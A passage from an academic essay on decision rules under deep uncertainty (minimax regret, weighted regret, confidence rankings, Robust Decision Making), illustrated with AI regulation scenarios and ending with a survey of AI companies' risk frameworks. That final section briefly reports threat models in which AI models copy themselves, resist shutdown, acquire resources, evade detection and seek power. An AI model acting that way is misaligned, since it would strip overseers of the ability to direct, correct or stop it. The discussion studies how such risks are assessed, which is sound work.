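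People who assign a probability to an event use the same probability from one decision to the next, unless they learn something about the event. The probabilities that minimax regret implies change without any such information. In the original table, the implied probability of C is 29 per cent. If engineers then invent the emergency shutdown system, which reduces the loss from light rules in C to 10 at almost no cost, the best mix becomes about 64 per cent light rules with the system and 36 per cent heavy rules, and the implied probability of C rises to 64 per cent. The invention provides no evidence about how likely C is, so a government that really believed the probability was 29 per cent would have no reason to revise its estimate.

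Insurance is an even plainer case. Suppose that, as a separate decision, the government can buy cover that pays 10 units if C happens. At a price of 1, minimax regret recommends buying 90 per cent of the cover, and the least favourable prior gives C a 10 per cent probability. At a price of 9, it recommends buying 10 per cent, and the prior gives C a 90 per cent probability. The implied probability is the price divided by the payout, so the insurer determines it by setting the price. Che and colleagues' problem is similar. The implied chance that the source is useless is 50 per cent with one signal and 59 per cent with two, although the number of signals is not evidence about the source's quality.

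Even if beliefs are nothing more than patterns in what people choose, as a follower of Savage might say, the probabilities implied by minimax regret are not beliefs. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if they had a utility function and one set of subjective probabilities that fits all of their choices. Minimax regret has a different least favourable prior for each problem, so someone who uses it and acts as if C had a 29 per cent chance does not thereby believe that C has that chance. Lim and Park likewise point out that the least favourable prior depends on the options and the decision rule, and that updating it need not give the decision-maker's actual beliefs.

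People who use minimax regret can also justify their choice without referring to belief. Manski describes the choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal" because no other option has a smaller worst-case shortfall from the best result. An official who gives this reason is not hiding an estimate of 29 per cent.

Critics can fairly infer that the rule is not neutral between views about C. When the theorem applies, they can calculate the least favourable prior and tell the government which beliefs would lead to the same policy. If nobody in the government could defend any of those beliefs, the recommendation needs a better argument than the absence of probabilities. Critics cannot infer, however, that the analysts held one of those beliefs.

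Defenders can reply that the calculation produces the 2/7, so nobody had to supply it. This reply doesn't work for a limit on the probability of C. Unless data establish the limit, analysts who write "at most 20 per cent" are stating an opinion about that probability before the calculation begins. The opinion is weaker than "exactly 20 per cent", but it leads to the same policy on the scenario measure when options can be mixed.

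## Graded confidence in place of one cutoff

Few analysts could say why a limit on the probability of scenario C should be 20 per cent and not 21. Halpern (2013), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, gives the example of someone who is fairly sure that a coin's probability of heads lies between 1/3 and 2/3. This person would hardly rule out a value just above 2/3, and may think values near 1/2 more likely than values near the ends. An unweighted credal set can't represent either belief. Several theorists have therefore tried to replace the single cutoff with degrees of confidence, or at least to use evidence or an ordering to help decide which probabilities to include.

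### Weighting the regrets

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each distribution p in the set a weight α(p) between 0 and 1, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. The weighted regret of option x is

the largest value, over all p in the set, of α(p) × (expected regret of x under p),

and the rule picks the option for which this is lowest. They use the scenario measure of regret. If every weight is 1, the rule is the one for ordinary credal sets. If the set contains a single distribution, the rule maximizes expected payoff. A distribution with a weight of 0.1 still counts, but its regrets must be ten times as large to have the same effect as those of a distribution with full weight. Splitting C into many versions, which can defeat a probability threshold, changes nothing here, because each distribution's expected regret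 adds the versions together.

Evidence changes the weights. After observing E, the analyst updates each distribution on E in the usual way and gives it the new weight

α(p) × p(E), divided by the largest such product in the set.

In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which is too many, depending on the height of the stairs. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both cases. Opening the box to check is worth 5,001 in the first case and −4,999 in the second. When both hypotheses have full weight, the largest regret is 10,000 for continuing or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks.

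A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cakes are unbroken. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing drops to about 3,900, and the robot continues. With an unweighted set, the robot would still check even after hearing that 990 cakes were unbroken, because both hypotheses would remain in the set with full weight.

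The government can do the same if its rival models of C also predict something observable. Suppose that in one model safeguards are sturdy, so they pass a stress test nine times in ten and C has a 5 per cent chance. In the other model safeguards are fragile, so they pass half the time and C has a 60 per cent chance. In both models the remaining probability goes to B, and test results don't change the chance of C within either model. Each model starts with a weight of 1.

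| Tests passed, with no failures | Weight of fragile model | Weighted regret: light, staged, heavy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33, 10.2, 8.6 | Heavy |
| 1 | 0.56 | 18.3, 5.7, 8.6 | Staged |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.7, 3.6, 8.6 | Staged |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3.1, 3.6, 8.6 | Light |

If all the weights start at 1 and only data change them, the analyst adds no opinion beyond the choice of models. That is an improvement on Gärdenfors and Sahlin's single threshold of reliability, which someone has to set. But Halpern says that the weights are in general as subjective as the probabilities, and that they come from likelihoods only in a special case. Halpern and Leung add that the source of the observations must be stable. Their method would be wrong for a coin whose bias changed with every toss, and equally wrong if tests of today's safeguards revealed little about later ones. If the rival models of C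 make the same observable predictions, every weight stays at 1 unless the analyst changes it by hand.

### A larger set when more is at stake

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, the decision theorist Brian Hill (2018) uses a series of credal sets, each inside the next, which he calls a confidence ranking. A person is more confident of a claim that is true of every distribution in a large set than of one that is true only throughout a small set. Hill compares the sets to circles of scientists, with the leading figures in the middle, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally the whole scientific community. If the leading figures all agree on a claim but the wider circles do not, the claim deserves limited confidence.

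To make a decision, the person follows three steps:

1. Judge how much is at stake.
2. Take the set that matches those stakes, with higher stakes calling for a larger set.
3. Apply a decision rule for credal sets to that set.

Hill calls the function that matches stakes to sets of distributions a cautiousness coefficient. He does not fix the decision rule used in the last step. In his examples, the rule is either to maximize the lowest expected payoff or to choose an option only if every distribution in the set favours it, but minimax regret can be used instead.

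Hill motivates the approach with a choice about flood or drought defences in two worlds. In a world without climate change, past weather would give fairly precise probabilities of future floods and droughts. In ours, climate science can't justify precise probabilities for regional weather. If the best guesses in the two worlds were the same, someone who maximized expected payoff would build the same defences in both. Hill thinks it more reasonable to let the choice depend on how sure people are of those guesses.

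He ties the set to the stakes because he thinks tools should suit the task, as a medium-sized hammer suits breaking up a bookcase and a wrecking ball suits demolishing a building. Likewise, it is pedantic to demand great confidence in a belief before using it in a trivial decision, and irresponsible to rely on hunches when many lives are at stake.

Suppose the government's experts have low confidence that the probability of C is at most 5 per cent, moderate confidence that it is at most 20, and high confidence that it is at most 60.

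| Stakes | Limit on C | Largest expected regret: light, staged, heavy | Minimax-regret choice | Options left if every distribution must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2.75, 3.6, 9 | Light | Light |
| Moderate | 20% | 11, 5.4, 9 | Staged | Light or staged |
| High | 60% | 33, 10.2, 9 | Heavy | All three |

Maximizing the lowest expected payoff gives the same three choices as minimax regret. (The regrets in the table use the scenario measure.) If every payoff in a local pilot scheme were a hundredth of the original, the government might choose light rules for the pilot and heavy rules for the country without changing its opinion of C.

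Hill argues that this is consistent, even though the payoffs differ only in scale. In his example, an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, yet pay well over 10 cents for the same bet with a $1 prize. Hill shows that a person who sets prices this way can still avoid any set of bets that guarantees a loss. The person gives up only the principle that betting odds should be the same at all stakes, and Hill sees no reason why rationality should require that principle.

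Hill's approach gives defenders of minimax regret a new answer to the charge that plausibility cutoffs bring subjective probabilities back. He wants experts to supply the confidence ranking and policymakers the caution. In his example, Ann and Bob have the same ranking for an urn of unknown composition, but with $1 billion at stake Ann considers every possible proportion of black balls and Bob only those from 25 to 75 per cent. They have the same beliefs, but Ann is less willing to rely on those she holds with limited confidence. A government that raises its limit on C from 20 to 60 per cent because more is at stake has likewise made a value judgment.

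However, the three limits are still opinions about how likely C is. Ranking them adds no information, since anyone who accepts that C is at most 20 per cent likely must also accept that it is at most 60 per cent likely. The result depends on which limit the government matches to which stakes, and measuring the stakes requires a list of scenarios. In the worked example, no option has a regret above 9 without C, but including C raises the largest regret to 55, and including the sleeping machine of scenario D raises it to at least 100. If any imaginable disaster could raise the stakes, every decision would call for the largest set.

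Hill also allows the stakes to be set either for the whole choice or for each option separately. If the government applied the 60 per cent limit to light rules, 20 per cent to staged rules and 5 per cent to heavy rules, the largest expected regrets would be 33, 5.4 and 9. Staged rules would then be chosen, whereas applying the 60 per cent limit to all three favours heavy rules.

The nested sets could also be entropy neighbourhoods of increasing radius around a baseline model. Hill suggests that the radius would reflect the policymaker's caution, which would help with one-off events, where no data can calibrate the radius. But the baseline would still need a probability for C.

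### Dropping distributions that fit the data badly

Alpha-cut updating starts with a wide credal set and discards any distribution that made the evidence much less likely than the best-fitting distribution did. The analyst chooses a level α between 0 and 1 and, after observing evidence E, keeps a distribution p only if p(E) is at least α times the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigned to E. The remaining distributions all count fully, so this is still a cutoff, but it depends on fit with the data.

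In the safeguards example, an α of 0.75 removes the fragile model after one passed test, because its relative likelihood has fallen to 0.56. The government then switches directly from heavy rules to light ones. With an α of 0.2, it makes the same switch after three passed tests. In neither case does it choose staged rules, which it would choose after one to three passes if it used weighted regret. Halpern and Leung criticize a similar method, by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, for introducing a "somewhat arbitrary" number.

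Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested alpha-cut updating on simulated bets about coins of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses, then either bet on heads or tails at a randomly varying price or abstained. A test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose probability of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and players remembered all earlier tosses. A Bayesian player started with a single distribution in which every bias was equally likely and updated it after each toss. A second player started with a wide credal set and updated and kept every distribution in it. The alpha-cut player started with the same wide set and used an α of 0.75. The two players with credal sets rated each option by its highest and lowest expected payoffs, giving three-quarters of the weight to the highest and one quarter to the lowest.

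The alpha-cut player did no better than the player who discarded nothing. Both matched the Bayesian's earnings when the coin was fair or moderately biased, but earned less when it was strongly biased. In one example, a coin has landed heads in eight of nine tosses and a bet on heads costs 0.7. The Bayesian puts the chance of heads at about 82 per cent and bets on heads, while the other two bet on tails.

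Peden and colleagues also report three problems that do not depend on the betting rule:

- After a single toss that lands heads, the alpha-cut player concludes that the coin is not fair.
- A player who starts with no limits on the bias puts the chance of heads between 75 and 100 per cent after one head, and still does so after 200 heads in a row.
- After three heads and one tail, the player puts the chance of heads above 73 per cent and the chance of tails above 72 per cent. At a price of 0.6 for each bet, the player buys both and is certain to lose 0.2.

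The last two problems seem to come from how Peden and colleagues apply the cut. They set the lower limit for heads at 0.75 times the upper limit, and do the same separately for tails. A cut based on the likelihood of the whole record would leave one set of distributions for both sides of the coin, so the two lower limits could not add up to more than 100 per cent. After 200 heads, it would rule out every chance of heads below about 99.9 per cent, because a coin with a lower chance would produce that record less than three-quarters as often as a two-headed coin.

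A single toss can still rule out a fair coin. If it lands heads, a fair coin had half the chance of producing that result that a two-headed coin had, so any α above 0.5 discards the fair coin. Lowering α to 0.5 would keep the fair coin, but a single roll would still rule out a fair die, which gives the observed face a probability of only one sixth. Peden and colleagues prefer a method based on confidence intervals, which did as well as the Bayesian while starting from the full range of 0 to 100 per cent. However, it used a significance level of 0.5, which they say its supporters would almost never use in science.

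### Ranking extreme scenarios below core ones

Anderson and Zachary propose ranking extreme scenarios below their core ones in likelihood, which requires less from the analyst than choosing a weight or a series of sets. For each core scenario and its extreme versions, the analyst finds the probabilities that maximise an option's expected regret while respecting the ranking. The analyst then treats each group as a single scenario and applies minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary call the result an "attractive compromise", because more scenarios contribute to the answer than under the ordinary rule. Planners who are willing to be more specific can add ratios, such as "C is at most a quarter as likely as B", which limits C's probability to 20 per cent.

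The ordering needs no numbers, but it depends on how planners divide the extremes. When C was a single extreme version of B, staged and heavy rules tied. If planners instead list two versions of C, each no more likely than B, the limit on the probability of C as a whole rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The largest expected regret of staged rules then rises from 9 to 11, and heavy rules win. Splitting a danger therefore gives it more influence here, although it can also drop the danger below a probability threshold where one is used. Planners can prevent this added influence by comparing all versions of C, taken together, with B. They must also decide which scenarios are core, because making C a core scenario removes the limit on its probability, and heavy rules win again.

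### Are the weights probabilities under another name?

If an analyst gives one model of C full weight and another a weight of 0.1, a critic can divide both weights by their total and call the results the probabilities that each model is right. Halpern and Leung accept that, for a finite set, these scaled weights are "effectively probabilities". Halpern cites an argument by Henry Kyburg and the computer scientist Judea Pearl that probabilities of probabilities are unnecessary because ordinary probabilities can serve the same purpose. In the safeguards example, the scaled weights after four passed tests are about 91 per cent for the sturdy model and 9 per cent for the fragile one. Averaging the two models with these weights gives C a probability of about 10 per cent, which the analyst could have stated directly.

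Halpern replies that the rule uses weights differently from probabilities. It takes the largest weighted regret instead of averaging the models, so a single distribution can't in general replace the weighted set. In the example, weighted regret moves to light rules after four passed tests, whereas an analyst who averaged the models would keep staged rules until the sixth. Weights also need not behave like probabilities when the set is infinite. An analyst can give a weight of 1 to every bias of a coin between 1/3 and 2/3, but a uniform probability over that range would give each exact bias probability zero.

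The same example shows a weakness of taking the largest value. After four tests, light rules have a weighted regret of 2.75 under the sturdy model and 3.1 under the fragile one, but the decision rule counts only the 3.1. Ignoring the 2.75 makes it less cautious here than plain averaging, which is odd for a rule meant for people who distrust their probabilities.

Hill raises a related objection to the approach of the economist Peter Klibanoff and colleagues, who assign probabilities to distributions but adjust each distribution's expected payoff before averaging, so that disagreement among the distributions can count against an option. Hill asks why someone who can state such precise probabilities should not simply multiply them. Not multiplying them means treating a 20 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a prize differently from a 10 per cent chance of it. The economist Massimo Marinacci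 answers that people may reasonably feel differently about randomness in the world and about their own ignorance of how it works. Hill's own ranking avoids the objection because it gives only an order, with no numbers to multiply.

These replies establish that weights and rankings need not work as probabilities once the calculation begins, but not that analysts can choose them without judging likelihood. An analyst who has no data and gives the 60 per cent model a weight of 0.1 seems to mean it is about a tenth as credible as the favoured model. Weights chosen this way add more subjective judgment than a plain limit on C, because the analyst has to choose a number for each model as well as the list of models.

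### Comparing one person's confidence with another's

Governments usually consult several experts, who may not mean the same thing by "high confidence". Hill cites psychological research on people who report ranges for uncertain quantities. They have to balance accuracy against informativeness, since a wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. One expert might therefore say that C is 5 to 20 per cent likely, while another with the same evidence says 1 to 60 per cent. The government could not tell whether the second expert was less sure or just more cautious.

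Hill raises this as a problem for single credal sets. With a confidence ranking, an expert reports several sets and leaves the choice among them to the policymaker. But a ranking orders only one person's beliefs. If one expert's largest set goes up to 20 per cent and another's goes up to 60, the government still doesn't know whether the two sets reflect the same degree of confidence. Hill's circles of scientists provide a public standard, since anyone can check whether all the professors agree. But the limit for the outermost circle depends on its most worried member, and somebody has to decide who belongs to it.

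A common benchmark might help. The government could ask each expert to imagine estimating the share of black balls in an urn by drawing some out. The expert would then say how many draws would make them as confident in that estimate as they are that C is at most 20 per cent likely. One expert might say 10 and another 1,000. The answers would put the experts on one scale, but they would also attach numbers to confidence, which Hill's ranking was designed to avoid. The government also could not check the answers against a record of similar events, because no such record exists for C.

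## Asking how likely a scenario must be to change the decision

Analysts who screen scenarios, limit probabilities or weight rival models judge likelihood before they compare the options. Users of RAND's Robust Decision Making method reverse this order. They test options over a wide range of futures, find the conditions under which each option does badly, and then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. The break-even probability is the probability at which the preferred option changes. If a scenario's probability is clearly above or below that point, analysts don't need a more exact estimate.

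Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, looks beyond standard benefit-cost analysis because combining everything people care about into one best estimate can conflict with the different values and world views they bring to climate decisions. People who disagree about how likely a drought is can still agree on how dry it would have to get before a reservoir failed, so it makes sense to start with that threshold.

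### From stress test to probability

As Helgeson and Mogensen and Thorstad describe the method, its users typically go through these steps:

1. Choose a goal, a few options and a model that predicts how each option would do.
2. Set a range for each uncertain quantity and sample futures from across the ranges.
3. Run the options in the sampled futures and record their regret, or whether they meet the goal.
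4. Take one option and look for simple conditions that separate the futures where it does badly from the rest.
5. Use those conditions to improve the option or design new ones, then repeat the test.
6. Ask how likely the remaining conditions are, and whether that is enough to reject the option.

Helgeson describes how Groves and Lempert applied the method to water supply in southern California in 2007. They compared 24 strategies that combined new supplies with more efficient use from 2000 to 2030. Their demand model had 16 uncertain inputs, and they ran it for 500 combinations of input values. They started from the strategy that looked best under the state's projections and counted it as failing in any run where another strategy beat it by more than a chosen amount.

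Three-quarters of the failures fell into two groups of futures. Following the strategy meant buying more supply than people needed in one group, "Soft Landing", and too little in the other, "Rapid Growth". Groves and Lempert defined both groups using only three of the 16 inputs: population growth, the water people save without any new programme, and the cost of efficiency measures. Planners then had to judge how likely these two groups and all other futures were, instead of judging a distribution over all 16 inputs.

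When a choice depends on two conditions, the break-even point is a boundary rather than a single number. Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes alone, technology subsidies alone and a combination of the two. Mogensen and Thorstad report that the choice between taxes alone and the combination depended on the probability of high damage from climate change and the probability that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so a policymaker who was confident that either was small could choose taxes alone without estimating the other.

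### Three bands for scenario C

In the stress test for AI regulation, light rules do badly in C (fast and harmful progress), and heavy rules do badly in A (slow progress) and B (fast and benign progress). Light and staged rules break even at the switch point found earlier, a probability of 3/43, or about 7 per cent.

If the remaining probability all goes to B, as in the least favourable prior, staged and heavy rules tie at a probability of 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If it all goes to A, where heavy rules have a regret of 8 instead of 9, they tie at 25 per cent.

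| Probability of C | Best option | Example | Expected regret: light, staged, heavy (A and B equally likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | Light | 3% | 1.7, 3.4, 8.2 |
| 7% to 25% | Staged | 15% | 8.3, 4.8, 7.2 |
| 25% to 29% | Staged or heavy | 27% | 14.9, 6.2, 6.2 |
| Above 29% | Heavy | 40% | 22, 7.8, 5.1 |

The government has to place the probability of C in one of three bands, for light, staged or heavy rules, but it doesn't have to supply a full distribution. An adviser who puts C at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 20 can both support staged rules. The division between A and B matters only when C is between 25 and 29 per cent, and choosing wrongly between staged and heavy rules in that range adds at most 0.75 units of expected regret.

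Mogensen and Thorstad contrast the robust approach with the philosopher John Broome's advice to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximize expected value. They think the main worry behind Robust Decision Making is that the best policy under one guess could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. The bands show when this worry is serious. Someone whose best guess for C is 6 per cent would choose light rules, which beat staged rules by only 0.4 units if the guess is right but lose by 5.6 if the true figure is 20 per cent. A best guess of 15 per cent is much safer to act on because the nearest break-even point is 8 percentage points away.

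With C on the list, minimax regret selects heavy rules whatever the probability of C, while break-even analysis favours staged rules if the government places that probability in the middle band. Break-even analysis uses regret to find each option's weaknesses and expected value to choose between the options. Its advice also depends on the size of the harm. If the payoff of light rules in C were −30 instead of −60, the first break-even point would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, and if it were −120, the point would fall to 3 per cent. Minimax regret selects heavy rules in all three cases.

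Far-fetched scenarios cause less trouble here than in a minimax-regret analysis. Suppose the government gives C a 40 per cent chance, divides the rest equally between A and B, and so favours heavy rules. Someone then proposes scenario D, in which heavy rules awaken the sleeping machine and cause a loss of 100 units. Staged rules would be the better choice only if D had a probability above about 3 per cent. Anyone who finds D absurd can leave it in the analysis without changing the decision. But if the loss were a billion units, the break-even probability would fall to about three in a billion, and few people could say with confidence whether D is more likely than that.

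### What the later judgment still requires

Saying that C is more than 7 and less than 25 per cent likely is a probability judgment, and without data it is a subjective one. So Robust Decision Making postpones and narrows the judgment but doesn't remove it. The narrowing is still useful because the payoffs determine the 7 and 25 per cent, whereas a panel that drops every scenario below 1 per cent has to choose that number without reference to the decision. Splitting C into fifty versions also makes no difference, because the government asks about the combined probability of all the futures in which light rules fail.

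Some people can't make even the narrower judgment. An adviser who puts the probability of C between 5 and 60 per cent spans all three bands, and would need a further rule, such as minimax regret over that range, to reach a recommendation. An official who thinks a one-off event has no probability can't answer at all. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that writers on deep uncertainty often call the likelihoods "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists but nobody can find it out. A government that shares this view still has to guess whether that probability is above or below 7 per cent.

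Postponing the judgment can make it less honest. By the time anyone asks how likely C is, everyone knows which answer leads to which policy, so an official who wants light rules can just answer "below 7 per cent". The government could guard against this by collecting experts' probability ranges for C before telling them the break-even points.

A break-even probability also requires a single figure for how badly an option does under the conditions in question. In the California study, results varied within both groups of simulated futures. The strategy succeeded in 37 per cent of the futures in "Soft Landing" and 39 per cent of those in "Rapid Growth". To calculate a group's average loss, analysts have to weight the futures in it, and if they count each one equally, they have assumed a probability distribution.

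Those weights can matter a lot. Suppose C covers a mild version, in which light rules have a regret of 25, and a severe version, in which they have a regret of 115. Staged rules have a regret of 15 in both. If the two versions are equally likely, the break-even probability between light and staged rules is about 5 per cent. If the mild version is nine times as likely as the severe one, the break-even probability is about 14 per cent. A government that thought C as a whole was 10 per cent likely would have to judge the relative likelihood of the two versions before it could choose.

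### Judgments in the initial range

Critics can also object that probability judgments enter at the second step, when analysts set the ranges. Helgeson reports that experts supply the upper and lower bounds, and that widening a quantity's range tends to make it more important in explaining why an option fails. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, make the same objection about distributions. Analysts use these methods when they can't represent uncertainty with probabilities, yet they have to choose bounds and distributions for the uncertain variables to run them.

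Suppose an option fails whenever some quantity exceeds 8. If analysts sample the quantity evenly between 0 and 10, the option fails in 20 per cent of futures. If they sample from a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 2, it fails in about 7 per cent, and if they sample evenly between 0 and 20, it fails in 60 per cent. Scoring options by the share of futures in which they succeed therefore gives this option three very different scores. The condition for failure is the same each time, so an analyst who reports that condition and leaves its likelihood for later relies less on the choice of sampling distribution. Minimax regret depends on whether the range ends at 10 or 20, but not on how the futures are spread within it.

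McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how much the spread matters in a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to allow into a lake in each of 100 years. Five quantities are uncertain, including how fast the lake removes pollution naturally. McPhail and colleagues generated 18,000 scenarios in 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets clustered around four very different futures, some ran in a line from favourable to unfavourable conditions, and some covered the whole space evenly. They scored 4,611 pollution plans on three outcomes, using 11 measures of robustness, including minimax regret.

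The scores often differed by more than 10 per cent between kinds of scenario set, but the plans usually ranked in much the same order. The main exceptions were measures based on the shape of the distribution of results. The number of scenarios in a set made little difference to the order. McPhail and colleagues conclude that in this case planners would reach similar decisions however they obtained their scenarios, but warn that the results are probably specific to the lake problem.

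That is encouraging for defenders of the method, with two reservations. McPhail and colleagues measured similarity with a rank correlation, which compares every pair of plans. The 4,611 plans form more than 10 million pairs, so swapping the best two would barely change the correlation, even though a town that can adopt only one plan would then adopt a different one. More importantly, all the sets came from within the same outer bounds. The study therefore tests different ways of choosing scenarios within a range, while the dispute about scenario C is over how far the range should extend.

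How wide a range the scenarios cover can reverse a choice, as it did in an airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, published in 2012 and cited by McPhail and colleagues. A fixed plan did better than one that adapted to events when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wider range. Planners confident that demand would stay within the narrow range had in effect chosen the fixed plan before running the model.

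Scenarios can also influence which options analysts design. McPhail and colleagues tested the same list of plans against every set of scenarios. In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) instead searched for the best reservoir designs for Tanzania's Rufiji basin under different groups of climate scenarios, and the resulting designs differed in important ways. This makes the initial range of scenarios harder to defend, because analysts can't choose an option at a later step if nobody designed it.

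Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested the claim that an analyst can explore futures without favouring any of them. They studied hundreds of holders of water rights in the Colorado River Basin and generated futures in four ways:

- an even sample centred on recent historical conditions
- scenarios based on climate projections
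- scenarios based on reconstructions of the climate before modern records
- an even sample wide enough to cover the other three.

The four designs led to different conclusions about which users' supplies were most robust and which uncertain factors mattered most. According to a summary in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages among users also varied starkly. These differences matter because planners use such results to decide which changes in climate or population to monitor. Quinn and colleagues recommend that planners compare several competing hypotheses, because there is no way to know which scenarios are most plausible.

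They also criticize the usual assumption that uncertain factors are independent. This seemingly neutral assumption can move C into a different band. Suppose the government's analysts give fast progress a 50 per cent chance and serious harm a 12 per cent chance. If they treat the two as independent, C has a probability of 6 per cent and light rules are best. But in the three scenarios on their list, harm occurs only when progress is fast, so C has a probability of 12 per cent and staged rules are best.

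One response is to give up on neutrality. *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management* (Doss-Gollin and Keller, 2022) puts the judgments into an explicit Bayesian analysis to make them transparent, using the example of a homeowner deciding how far to raise a house to protect it from coastal floods. If analysts have to choose distributions anyway, stating them openly is better than letting a sampling program supply them. But a government whose advisers can't agree on a distribution may still agree on a probability band, and in that case the explicit analysis requires more agreement than the decision does.

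Users of Robust Decision Making can reply that the initial range should be very wide. This reply is stronger for them than for users of minimax regret, because they can add an improbable scenario without giving it full effect. The danger is omission, since nobody asks for the break-even probability of a scenario outside the range. The government could partly protect itself by asking about a disaster it can't describe. Any future in which light rules have a regret of 55 and staged rules 15 has the same effect on the choice as C, even if nobody knows how it would come about. But heavy rules might also cause the unknown disaster, so someone would still have to judge which policy it was more likely to affect.

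## Plausibility tests in AI risk assessment

AI companies and public bodies already have to decide which AI scenarios deserve attention. In most of their documents, they screen risks without calculating regret, which would require comparing each option with the best one in every scenario. They choose which dangers to test for, guard against or study, and then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A government could use their list of risks in a minimax-regret analysis, and the reasons for including each risk would then affect its choice of policy.

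### A causal path to severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ChatGPT developer's policy on new capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
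- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would be on the scale just described.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly put it right.

Three areas meet all five: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research.

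"Plausible" here means that a mechanism exists, much as in Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle. OpenAI can apply this test without estimating a probability, but the test has the same weakness as Steel's because it admits very remote paths as well as likely ones. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI uses "plausible" to describe likelihood, stating that the policy covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching one of its capability thresholds.

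OpenAI's other criteria exclude more areas. It keeps five in a second group, which it studies but does not track, either because nobody can yet measure them rigorously or because they cause no direct harm and only weaken other safeguards. Two of them are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (a model copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources). OpenAI judged that the threat models for both were "not yet sufficiently mature". It moved nuclear and radiological risks to the same group, citing the physical barriers to building a weapon, which make the harm less likely, and the need for a classified setting to study the subject fully, which only makes the harm harder to assess.

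The "net new" criterion comes closest to a measure of regret. A disaster that happens whatever the government chooses creates no regret, and OpenAI similarly disregards harm that people could already cause without its models. It may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Both rules depend on the difference OpenAI's own choice makes. A regret calculation would also have to count what people lose when OpenAI withholds a useful model, which none of the five criteria covers.

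### Lists that regulators require

OpenAI uses a different list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet its legal obligations. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Its categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The new list included harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, although OpenAI was still at an early stage of working out how to assess it.

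These categories match the four in the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess those four risks and look for others. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how it could happen, then estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, in words or numbers. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, offers companies a template based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Companies using it first identify risks, then analyse them, then decide whether to accept them.

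A company that signs the Code therefore can't leave out loss of control by calling it implausible. It can still choose which loss-of-control scenarios to describe, and a minimax-regret analysis that includes only mild ones could give the same answer as one that includes none. The Code also asks for probabilities, but outsiders may not see any. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation. But the tiers it publishes for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evading detection or completing complex projects, and give no probability that harm will follow.

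The International AI Safety Report 2026, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes futures in which AI progress by 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates sharply. The report attaches no probabilities to these futures, so readers have to supply their own, as Schneider warned would happen with the climate scenarios of 2000. The government in the worked example could use the slow future as scenario A and base B (fast and benign) and C (fast and harmful) on the faster ones, but it would still have to decide whether to include C.

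*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If a company never wrote a scenario down, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff rejected it or failed to think of it. The paper also points out that established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and that emerging AI practices do not fully follow such standards.

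### Rating the evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, base plausibility on the quality and direction of evidence. They define loss of control as a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system, and concentrate on systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal. From published threat models they took eight properties that could contribute to this outcome. They then selected 19 studies of those properties, mainly for their influence and relevance, and graded them as follows:

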